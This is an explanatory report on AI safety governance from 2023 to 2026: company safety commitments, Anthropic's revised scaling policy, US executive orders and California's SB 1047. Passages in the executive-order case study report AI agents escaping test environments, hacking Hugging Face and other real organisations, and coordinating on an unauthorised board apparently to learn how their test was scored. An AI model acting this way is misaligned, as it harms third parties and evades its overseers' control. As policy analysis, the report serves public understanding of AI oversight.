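| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Eight companies scored zero; the average was 34.4 per cent |
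| Help people identify AI-generated audio and images | The average was 92.2 per cent, but half the companies made no such models |
| Publish capabilities, limits and safety tests | All 16 reported capabilities |
| Research societal risks and protect privacy and children | Only Google and Inflection documented safety teams with real authority |
| Apply AI to major problems and educate the public | No company documented enough work on public understanding |

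The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. Two researchers scored each company separately, and both had to give a source and a quotation for every score. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 per cent. The average was about 53 per cent.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17 per cent, while the results section gives 22.9. The lower figure must be right. With three indicators and 16 companies, 48 points were available. Eleven companies scored zero and the other five scored at most two each, so the total cannot exceed 10 points, or 20.8 per cent.

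A score of zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, not that a company broke its promise. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. The original text also covered only models more powerful than the best available in July 2023, so a company that made weaker models might have committed to very little. The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6 per cent of items, but they would have agreed on about half by chance, because roughly half the scores were positive.

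The larger problem is that the audit can't show whether the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories scored an average of 69 per cent and the next eight 44.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were already a better fit for the early signatories' ordinary business. If so, the White House mostly collected descriptions of what the leading companies were already doing. An earlier check by a journalist at *MIT Technology Review*, which Wang and colleagues summarise, found progress on testing and watermarking but less on sharing information. It has the same weakness because it relied on the companies' own answers.

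### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies repeated most of the White House practices at Seoul in May 2024 and added eight more specific promises:

- Assess a frontier model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training.
- Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards.
- Explain how safeguards will keep risks below those thresholds.
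- Set out what happens if a model crosses one and, in the extreme case, don't develop or deploy it.
- Keep investing in the ability to do all this.
- Assign responsibility and resources inside the company.
- Tell the public how the work is going, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.
- Explain what part outsiders play, if any.

The companies also promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. This was easier to check than anything in the White House text, because a framework either exists or doesn't. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 12 companies with such frameworks by early 2026, including Anthropic, which published the first in September 2023. By then, four more companies had joined the original 16 signatories, so even if all 12 frameworks came from signatories, eight of the 20 had none that Williams and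 Freund counted. Publishing a framework also fulfills only the easiest promise on the list. The fourth promise, under which a company might have to give up a valuable model, matters most, but the company chooses the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had inspired much of this. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic removed that pledge on 24 February 2026.

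Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. First, its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone, especially protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers. A worry about rivals lay behind these reasons. An executive told *TIME*, as Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

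Williams and Freund describe another argument, probably the best one. If declaring that a model has reached a dangerous level triggers an expensive pause, a company has a reason not to declare it. A strict pledge can therefore make its risk assessments less honest.

The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. A footnote in the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened this to any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which by 2026 described an ordinary competitor.

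In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. It kept its existing safeguards but turned stricter ones into recommendations for the whole industry, which it would adopt if others did or if it had a clear lead. The roadmap's goals are explicitly not binding, and some were easy to meet. In April Anthropic announced that it had achieved one by launching some research projects.

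The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. Williams and Freund ended up mildly in favour of the change, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They concede that deploying a model in breach of a pause pledge would have caused a scandal, whereas a report that admits to high risk and then justifies deployment probably won't. They also make a complaint that is hard to answer, which is that if competition is the obstacle, Anthropic should by its own logic push much harder for laws that bind its competitors.

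The change also sits awkwardly with the fourth Seoul promise, which Anthropic had signed but no government could enforce.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Five months later, on 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI developers revived the idea of slowing down by publishing "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development if that became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

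The signatories were still a small minority of staff. They made up 9.8 per cent of employees at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and DeepMind, according to figures quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. These percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn. A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter of them anonymous.

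A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, along with at least one other company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, and later that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development". No pledge is known to have stopped any training. The breach probably got the letter more attention and perhaps more signatures, but it doesn't seem to have been the focusing event that produced it. The signatories based their case on the automation of AI research and didn't mention the breach, and Anthropic tied its endorsement to research it had published in June.

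Careful wording also helped. The signatories asked for the option to slow down later, and wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone, complained that this understated the danger and that "emerging risks" could mean anything from hacking to extinction. Thezvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, since it let people with different fears sign the same text. Both are probably right, so the 1,200 signatures are good evidence of support for preparing a slowdown, but not for having one.

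In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that companies must slow the growth of capabilities because AI was speeding up its own development and a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed first giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone.

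| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Amodei's essay, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who signed | Mostly people outside the leading developers | Scientists and the heads of three leading developers | Over 1,200 employees of frontier developers | One chief executive |
| What they asked for | A six-month halt, by government order if necessary | Recognition of the risk | Government help in building the means to slow down | A slower pace, with outside checks |
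| What followed | No halt; wide press coverage | A public response from Sunak, then a summit | Endorsement by OpenAI and Anthropic | Support from rival executives; refusal from Trump |

Amodei thinks the six-month pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. That is a decent argument against a pause in 2023, but not against the regulators, audits and tracking of computing power that the letter's organisers also wanted, which take years to build. The signatories of July 2026 complained that the world still lacked such tools.

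Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the essay, and OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back. Alberto also mentions the suspicion that the essay was marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public. A slowdown that applied to everyone would benefit the two leading companies, and Amodei wrote that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The essay is consistent with both the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory and sincere alarm.

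By November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that the voluntary White House Accord of September advocated similar steps. He now wanted legislation, including speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi found that the promise of employee-like access had weakened within about two months, because the companies had intellectual property to protect.

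### Preparation for law, or a substitute?

There is a strong case that one kind of voluntary commitment, the published safety framework, prepared the way for law. Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Anthropic makes a similar claim, which reflects well on the company, but the legislature's own findings in SB 53 support it.

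Legislators did not do the same with the promise to stop, and SB 53 doesn't order anyone to halt a dangerous model. They adopted the commitments that burdened companies least and left voluntary the one that could have made a company give up a product. Anthropic withdrew its version of that promise when keeping it began to look burdensome.

In 2023, the companies said they would keep their White House promises until regulation on the same issues came into force. More than three years later, Congress had passed no such law. The promises therefore look like a substitute for legislation, but this doesn't show that they caused the delay, since Congress fails to pass most bills. Showing that would require evidence that a legislator dropped a bill because of the companies' promises. The closest to direct evidence is OpenAI's request in March 2025 for a voluntary partnership alongside relief from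 state laws. That attempt at substitution suffered a setback when the Senate dropped a proposed freeze on those laws.

In a September letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), some legislators asked the laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify, but said they didn't see it as a replacement for government action. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, similarly argued that companies should set standards alongside legislation because laws take time.

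Anthropic has meanwhile kept asking governments to require what it already does. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require safety frameworks, and proposes that the law also require regular risk reports, which the company had begun publishing in February. This is a fairly reliable way to get modest rules passed, because at least one large developer has shown that they are affordable and has a reason to want its rivals to bear the same cost. It is much less promising for rules that no developer has tried to follow, such as a limit on how fast AI is developed.

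## Case study: United States executive orders on frontier models

A president can act on an AI safety proposal without Congress, and the next president can undo it just as quickly. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and within three months the Commerce Department was using it to make developers report their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### Biden's order and the campaign against it

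The reporting duty covered companies training, or planning to train, models with more than 10^26 operations. These companies had to report test results but did not have to pass the tests. The duty gave officials no power to stop a release, even after an alarming result.

No model then known to exist had been trained with enough computation to reach the threshold, either. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training computation, estimates that the first released model to cross it was xAI's Grok 3, which came out in February 2025, a month after the reporting duty ended. Officials may still have learned a lot from reports on planned models, but they never published those reports.

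The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government survey companies about the country's industrial base. Commerce had long used it to question manufacturers about their supply chains. Conservative critics objected that Congress had written the law for mobilisation, not to supervise software companies in peacetime. The objection is weak against a one-off survey but stronger against permanent reporting, and in September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. No court ruled on the objection. Commerce hadn't finished the rule when Biden left office. That made the duty much easier to remove, because an agency usually has to invite comments and give reasons before repealing a final rule.

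Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, oversaw the drafting of the order, and the companies' voluntary commitments of July 2023 supplied some of the content. That December, Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had also helped write the order and had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy earlier in the year. Critics believed that a network of donors worried about extinction was steering federal policy. The grants may well have paid for expertise that the White House then used, much as Hall and Deardorff describe lobbying, but that doesn't show that Biden's staff needed persuading. Reed told the Associated Press that Biden was already worried about AI before he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which added to his concern.

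Opposition formed quickly. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, complained that the order would keep new competitors out of the market. This is Stigler's argument, although NetChoice represents incumbents. Trump promised in December 2023 to cancel the order. Republicans repeated the promise in their July 2024 platform, saying that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI.

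The campaign probably explains why the order became a named target, but the reporting duty might have ended even if no company had objected to it, because Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda together that day. The platform's wording also suggests that Republicans disliked the order's provisions on discrimination at least as much as its tests for dangerous models.

### What ended and what survived

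Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179. He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with the goal of American dominance in AI, though quite a lot survived. He also told them to write an action plan within 180 days.

| Part of Biden's policy | What happened to it |
| --- | --- |
| Reports on training, security and red-team tests | Ended in January 2025; Commerce never completed the quarterly rule |
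| The AI Safety Institute, which Commerce set up days after the order | Continued under a new name, with a narrower focus on security |
| Chief AI officers in agencies, and checks on risky government uses of AI | The White House budget office kept both in revised form in April 2025 |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Trump ordered a rewrite in May 2025 |
| The 10^26 threshold | Lost its federal use, but states copied it |

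The AI Action Plan of July 2025 did more to address the risks of dangerous models than its deregulatory reputation suggests. It acknowledged that developers poorly understand the inner workings of frontier models, and recommended research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on keeping models under control. It called for the renamed institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and for federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. But the plan imposed no duty on developers, and although the government could still study dangerous models, it had given up its right to be told about them.

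The center therefore needed the companies' consent. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Commerce announced agreements with frontier developers early in 2026 to test models before release. The order that Trump nearly signed in May would mostly have extended this arrangement.

### The cancelled signing

Anthropic had refused to release its Mythos model to the public because it was so good at finding security flaws, including in the systems of banks and hospitals. Tech Policy Press describes five weeks of debate within the administration before the planned signing. Under the resulting draft, which was leaked, developers could ask whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model" and, if it did, give the government access for up to 90 days before public release. The draft explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, and most of its text dealt with defending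 the government's own computers.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had recently left his post as Trump's AI and crypto adviser, saw the draft early that week. He indicated that he could accept it but wanted a shorter window, according to Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, which relays the Washington Post's reporting. On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the heads of five companies to a signing the next afternoon. Sacks began raising objections that night. The White House called off the ceremony on Thursday, about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air.

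Reporters disagreed about who had changed Trump's mind. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* was among the articles that relayed Politico's account, while Semafor had its own sources. The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump’s AI order?* reported the denials.

| Account | Who changed Trump's mind | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Politico | Sacks, who phoned Trump that morning without telling White House staff | An unnamed senior White House official, among others |
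| Washington Post | Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg | Three unnamed people |
| Semafor | The same three men, who appealed to sympathetic economic officials and vice-presidential staff | Unnamed people |
| Musk | Not him: he spoke to Trump only after Trump had declined to sign | His own public post |
| Meta | Not Zuckerberg: he spoke to Trump only after the order had fallen | Company statement |

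The denials and the Post's account may conflict less than they seem to. A Greek version of the Post's story, enikos.gr's *Τι μπλόκαρε το αναμενόμενο διάταγμα Τραμπ για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, cites one of the unnamed sources as saying that Trump decided to postpone after talking to Sacks and other industry leaders, spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg later that afternoon, and then told his staff that the order could not go ahead. If that account is right, Musk and Zuckerberg didn't stop the ceremony, though they may have reinforced a decision he had already made.

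All the accounts of who intervened include Sacks, but the reporters may have spoken to the same few officials, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Those officials also had a reason to blame an outsider rather than admit that the president disliked their draft. Sources quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) gave a blunter explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation". Reports that OpenAI supported the order also rely on unnamed sources. Trump gave his own reason, the race with China, on the record.

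### Would voluntary review have stayed voluntary?

Sacks reportedly argued that companies would feel obliged to seek clearance whatever the order said, for fear of the consequences. He also thought reviews would delay minor updates, and that a future administration could make a lightly applied system harsh. Officials answered that the order covered only frontier models, not small updates, and that it would not bind a future administration.

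The answer about minor updates is reasonable if the threshold is clear, but the National Security Agency was to set that threshold with a classified test. The answer about future presidents doesn't address much of Sacks's point. He had said on his podcast that "doomers" wanted to use Mythos to build permanent machinery in Washington. Even with no legal obligation to continue the existing reviews, a later president who inherited trained testers, secure facilities and cooperative companies would find it much easier to introduce compulsory review.

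His claim about pressure is also plausible, since the federal government can hurt an AI company in many ways unrelated to testing. The Pentagon, for example, had already designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". But if the government can pressure companies without an order, cancelling the order doesn't protect them. Frazier and Rozenshtein made roughly this reply, warning that officials would still get access to models through back channels, on terms they set case by case.

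### The order of 2 June

Trump signed a version of the order twelve days after refusing to. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, whose sources are also unnamed, credits White House chief of staff Susie Wiles with reviving the order alongside Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, over Sacks's initial resistance.

*White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as "nearly identical" to the leaked May draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences: the window is shorter, and the drafters of the testing scheme must also consult the Secretary of Commerce.

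The shorter window is less of a victory for industry than it sounds, because the 30 days run only until a model's release to "trusted partners". The government helps to select those partners, and the published order sets no limit on how long they may have the model before everyone else. Just Security says this could allow indefinite control of the market if companies cooperate. If partners had exclusive access for 75 days, the public would wait 105 days in total, longer than the May draft's maximum.

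The phone calls of 21 May led to a twelve-day delay and perhaps a shorter first stage, but the review itself, which was what Sacks had objected to, remained.

### Compulsory controls within weeks

The administration went far beyond its own order. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that officials imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models before they had put the voluntary process into effect. Anthropic had to take Fable off the market. In late June the administration pressed OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. At about the same time, it partly lifted the controls on Anthropic's most advanced model but kept Fable 5 blocked without explaining why.

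Adam Thierer, a libertarian technology analyst quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), concluded that the vetting was "not voluntary at all". Sacks was right in one respect, since the government did end up deciding who could use new models. But officials did it with export controls, which they could have used even if Trump had never signed the order. The events of June fit Frazier and Rozenshtein's warning about improvised control at least as well.

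Some in the industry then began asking for rules. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, said there was a "real need for a formal process" to replace one-off licensing. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, described an "almost complete moratorium on new releases". Khan was comparing Biden's record favourably with Trump's, but it is true that Biden's order had never blocked a model.

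Another draft order went further than voluntary testing by calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that build state-of-the-art models, according to two people who had seen it and were cited in The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Such a body makes and enforces rules for its own industry, usually under government supervision. American stockbrokers have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can fine or expel its members. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stalled the proposal. If that is accurate, it is better evidence of industry's influence than the cancelled signing, because this order had not reappeared by early December.

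### The break-ins and the White House Accord

That summer, real incidents bore out an earlier warning about what AI agents might do. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly, some as early as April.

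In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, and Amodei published his essay on slowing down. Sacks was unmoved and suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). His theory about motives can't explain away the break-ins.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These promises are voluntary and no law enforces them, although Trump called them "morally binding". The same day he signed an order instructing agencies to treat "Super Intelligence" as the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

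Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its leaders must review how agencies learn of AI breaches and recommend what the federal government should do about AI, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Their report is due within 120 days, around 1 February 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton had already rejected a pause and said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with AI's harms. In an interview summarised in The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*, even Bessent, who had helped to rescue the June order, called warnings of existential risk alarmist and told the laboratories to police themselves. Officials can evidently support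 government tests of a model's hacking ability without seeing AI as a catastrophic risk.

Within three days of the November elections, the White House called off a technology panel that was to include Zuckerberg and Huang (Rowe, *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*, 2026). The timing suggests that the White House was embarrassed to be seen with technology executives, but a cancelled meeting is weak evidence of a new policy. In late November, Trump attacked Fox News for still using the words "artificial intelligence" (RadarOnline, *Trump Renews War on 'Artificial Intelligence'*, 2026).

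### Did events or companies bring the issue back?

Frontier AI may have returned to the White House agenda in 2026 because focusing events forced it there, or because powerful companies had begun to want rules. The five decisions of that year help distinguish between these explanations.

| Decision | Recent event | Companies' reported positions | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 May: testing order | Mythos | OpenAI in favour; others wanted a shorter window or no order | Postponed |
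| 2 June: testing order | Still Mythos | No reported change | Signed |
| June: export controls | New Anthropic models | No known company support | Imposed |
| Summer: self-regulatory body | Dates too uncertain to match | Heads of Meta, Nvidia and xAI reportedly opposed | Stalled |
| 29 September: Accord | Break-ins, Coxon's resignation | All six companies signed | Voluntary promises |

Events explain the June order's subject better than its timing. The order deals almost entirely with cyberattacks, the danger that Mythos had made vivid, and leaves out biological weapons, which Biden's order had covered. If the administration had embraced AI safety in general, the order would probably have been broader. But Mythos was just as dangerous on 21 May, when Trump refused to sign, as on 2 June, when he agreed to. The persistence of Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross, who acted as policy entrepreneurs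 inside the government, seems to have made the difference.

The break-ins are harder for the focusing-event theory to explain. Unlike the Mythos announcement, they affected real organisations, and safety groups were ready to use them. Yet the Accord that followed was no more binding than the June order. One of Birkland's conditions is that officials and the public learn of an event at about the same time as industry. That condition may not have been met, because the developers investigated their own agents and chose when to describe much of what they found.

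Changes in what companies wanted explain the timing even less well. In March 2025, OpenAI asked for a voluntary federal partnership and Anthropic asked for government testing, more than a year before Trump signed anything similar. Lekas's call for a formal process came after the export controls, so it can't have caused them. Companies' wishes mattered more in September. Amodei proposed outside evaluators on September 12, Altman promised to match him, and seventeen days later the Accord included an external auditor. Meta and Nvidia also signed, although their chief executives had reportedly fought the self-regulatory body, which suggests that the text was weak enough for reluctant companies to accept.

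Neither explanation accounts for Trump's own voters. Days before the cancelled signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives urged him to require testing of advanced models, and AI was becoming unpopular as he faced midterm elections. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) relays a Politico report that White House staff had split into three camps over regulation. Outside pressure could therefore have strengthened a group that already wanted to act. No published document shows whether Wiles used that argument when she took the order back to Trump.

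## Case study: state bills on frontier models, from SB 1047 to the laws of 2026

Unlike the White House, state legislatures publish every version of a bill, and letters to legislators often become public. The record for California's SB 1047 is unusually good because one company sent legislators an itemised list of the changes it wanted about three weeks before they amended the bill.

### SB 1047 as introduced

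Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, released an outline of SB 1047 in September 2023 and introduced the bill in February 2024, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. In California, a bill's sponsors are the groups that bring it to a legislator. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), lists three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The first is the political arm of the non-profit that published the extinction statement of May 2023. The other two also sponsored SB 53 later.

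The original text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), started by requiring developers to decide, before training a large model, whether they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that it would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, and causing at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks or through crimes the model committed on its own.

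A developer that answered yes had to certify this under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and was exempt from most of the other duties. One that answered no had to protect the model from theft, build the means to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan with tests that outsiders could repeat. It could not start training if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained. After training, it had to test the model and could not release it if it posed the same kind of risk. It had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

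A developer could have used the first option if its new model would score lower on the relevant benchmarks than a model already judged safe, but a company building its most capable model yet could rarely have expected that.

Wiener argued that the bill "codifies commitments" companies had already made. This was true of the testing and the safety plans, which resembled the White House promises of 2023. But the companies had not committed to the bill's shutdown duty, its perjury clause, its uniform public prices for access to models and computing clusters, or its identity checks on customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

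### How the text changed

The Assembly's Appropriations Committee passed an amended bill on 15 August 2024, and the legislature sent it to Governor Gavin Newsom at the end of the month. The table compares the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), with the original bill and with SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later.

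| Clause | SB 1047 as introduced | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 | Who had pressed for a change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 operations; heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue | Start-ups and their investors |
| Shutdown | All copies in the possession of "a person" | Training, and copies the developer controls | No duty | Open-source developers |
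| Fine-tuned models | Original developer answers for modified copies | Whoever spends over $10 million on large-scale fine-tuning becomes the developer | Developer's own fine-tuning counts towards the threshold | Anthropic, open-source developers |
| State action before harm | Penalties possible; injunctions only for harm or imminent risk | Injunctions possible; main penalties only for harm or imminent risk | Penalties for breaking disclosure and reporting duties, or the company's own plan | Anthropic |
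| New agency | Frontier Model Division | Board of Frontier Models | None | Anthropic |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Every year from 2026 | None | Future of Life Institute, for audits |
| Whistleblowers | Employees who report violations | Also contractors, and reports of dangerous models that break no law | Employees who work on safety risks | Anthropic, for narrower protection |
| Largest penalty | 10 per cent of development cost, then 30 per cent | 10 per cent of computing cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation | Anthropic, against early penalties |

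Some of the changes strengthened the bill. In April 2024 the Future of Life Institute asked for mandatory audits, arguing that companies "should not be grading their own homework". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee then proposed requiring audits from 2028, and the final text moved the start date to 2026. Each round of amendments also expanded protection for whistleblowers.

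The clearest link between a request and an amendment involves Anthropic. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. Mainly, it wanted the bill to rely on deterrence instead of enforcement before a catastrophe. Developers would have to publish a safety plan and be honest about it, but could choose its contents. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability.

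Legislators made many of the changes Anthropic had requested. They removed the Frontier Model Division, the perjury clause, the pricing rule and the explicit power to have a model's weights deleted. They also made the quality of a company's safety plan relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care. But they kept the checks on cloud customers, the 72-hour deadline and the protection for contractors, all of which Anthropic had wanted to cut or relax. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and said its benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

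This dated evidence is close to proof that Anthropic influenced the text, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was the only influence. Investors had also attacked the perjury clause, and Wiener needed votes in the Assembly. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the amendments weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass.

The amendments to SB 1047 changed how the state could enforce the bill before harm occurred. Under the original text, a court could grant an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent risk, but the state could seek penalties without either. Under the final text, the main penalties required harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but the attorney general could seek an injunction for any violation. Anthropic listed this injunction power among its remaining concerns. The amended bill therefore still allowed lawsuits before harm, although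 the amendments are commonly summarized as having ended them.

The legal standard also changed, from reasonably excluding a danger to taking "reasonable care" against it. California's ordinary negligence law already imposes a duty of care, as the state Senate Judiciary Committee noted in April. The bill's supporters could therefore say that the August version mostly clarified what courts might have required of developers anyway. That version still gave the state a way to enforce the duty before anyone was hurt.

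### Which objections were right

The most alarming claim, that developers could go to prison merely for failing to anticipate misuse of their models, was wrong. It came from Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, and some of the founders it backs. Under the original bill, developers risked a perjury charge only if they wilfully lied to the state. By April the bill also protected a developer that made a good-faith error, as long as it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped running the model until it complied.

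The fear of perjury charges had a small basis in fact. California law treats an unqualified statement that the speaker doesn't know to be true as equivalent to a known falsehood, so an executive asked to vouch for a model that hadn't been trained yet might reasonably have wanted legal advice. But the August amendments removed perjury from the bill entirely, so the fear had no basis by the time the bill reached Newsom.

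Start-ups had a better case against the original bill than against the final one. The first definition covered any model that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. Because training methods keep improving, a small company might have been able to build such a model within a few years at modest cost. The $100 million test solved most of this problem. It isn't clear who first asked for the test, which was already in the bill when Anthropic wrote in July.

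The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) was not satisfied, and wrote to Wiener on 2 August that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's position as the global leader in technology. The investors were partly worried about start-ups that will never spend $100 million on training but may depend on an open-weight model from a company that does. Those start-ups would suffer if that company stopped publishing its models.

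Meta, which published such models, pressed this point. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes a letter in which Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, claimed that the bill would jeopardise open-source models and "rely on standards that do not exist". The final text no longer required developers to be able to shut down copies they didn't control. This resolved the simplest version of the open-source complaint, but developers were still responsible for what others did to those copies.

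It is hard to say how far that responsibility extended, because the final definition of a derivative seems to contain a mistake. One clause covers copies fine-tuned with a limited amount of computation but at a cost of more than $10 million. Read literally, that excludes the cheap fine-tuning that could remove a model's safeguards, which legislators presumably most wanted to cover. A court would have had to decide what they meant, so OpenAI's complaint about an uncertain legal environment, reported by ThePrint, was reasonable, at least on this clause.

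Sherman's complaint about standards was also partly right. The original bill required developers to implement "all covered guidance", including guidance that the Frontier Model Division had not yet written. By late July, the bill required them only to consider it. The trade group Chamber of Progress went further and called the dangers "speculative fiction". The Senate committee replied that leading scientists and executives had publicly warned of them. This was a good answer to the charge that the sponsors had invented the risk, but it didn't show that developers knew how to test for it. Anthropic took the risk seriously but thought the science was too immature for detailed rules.

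Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" and stressed that it created no licensing regime. They were right that no official had to approve a model. Developers still carried a real burden, though one much lighter than a licence, because they had to hold back a model if they found an unreasonable risk, and a court might later disagree with their judgement.

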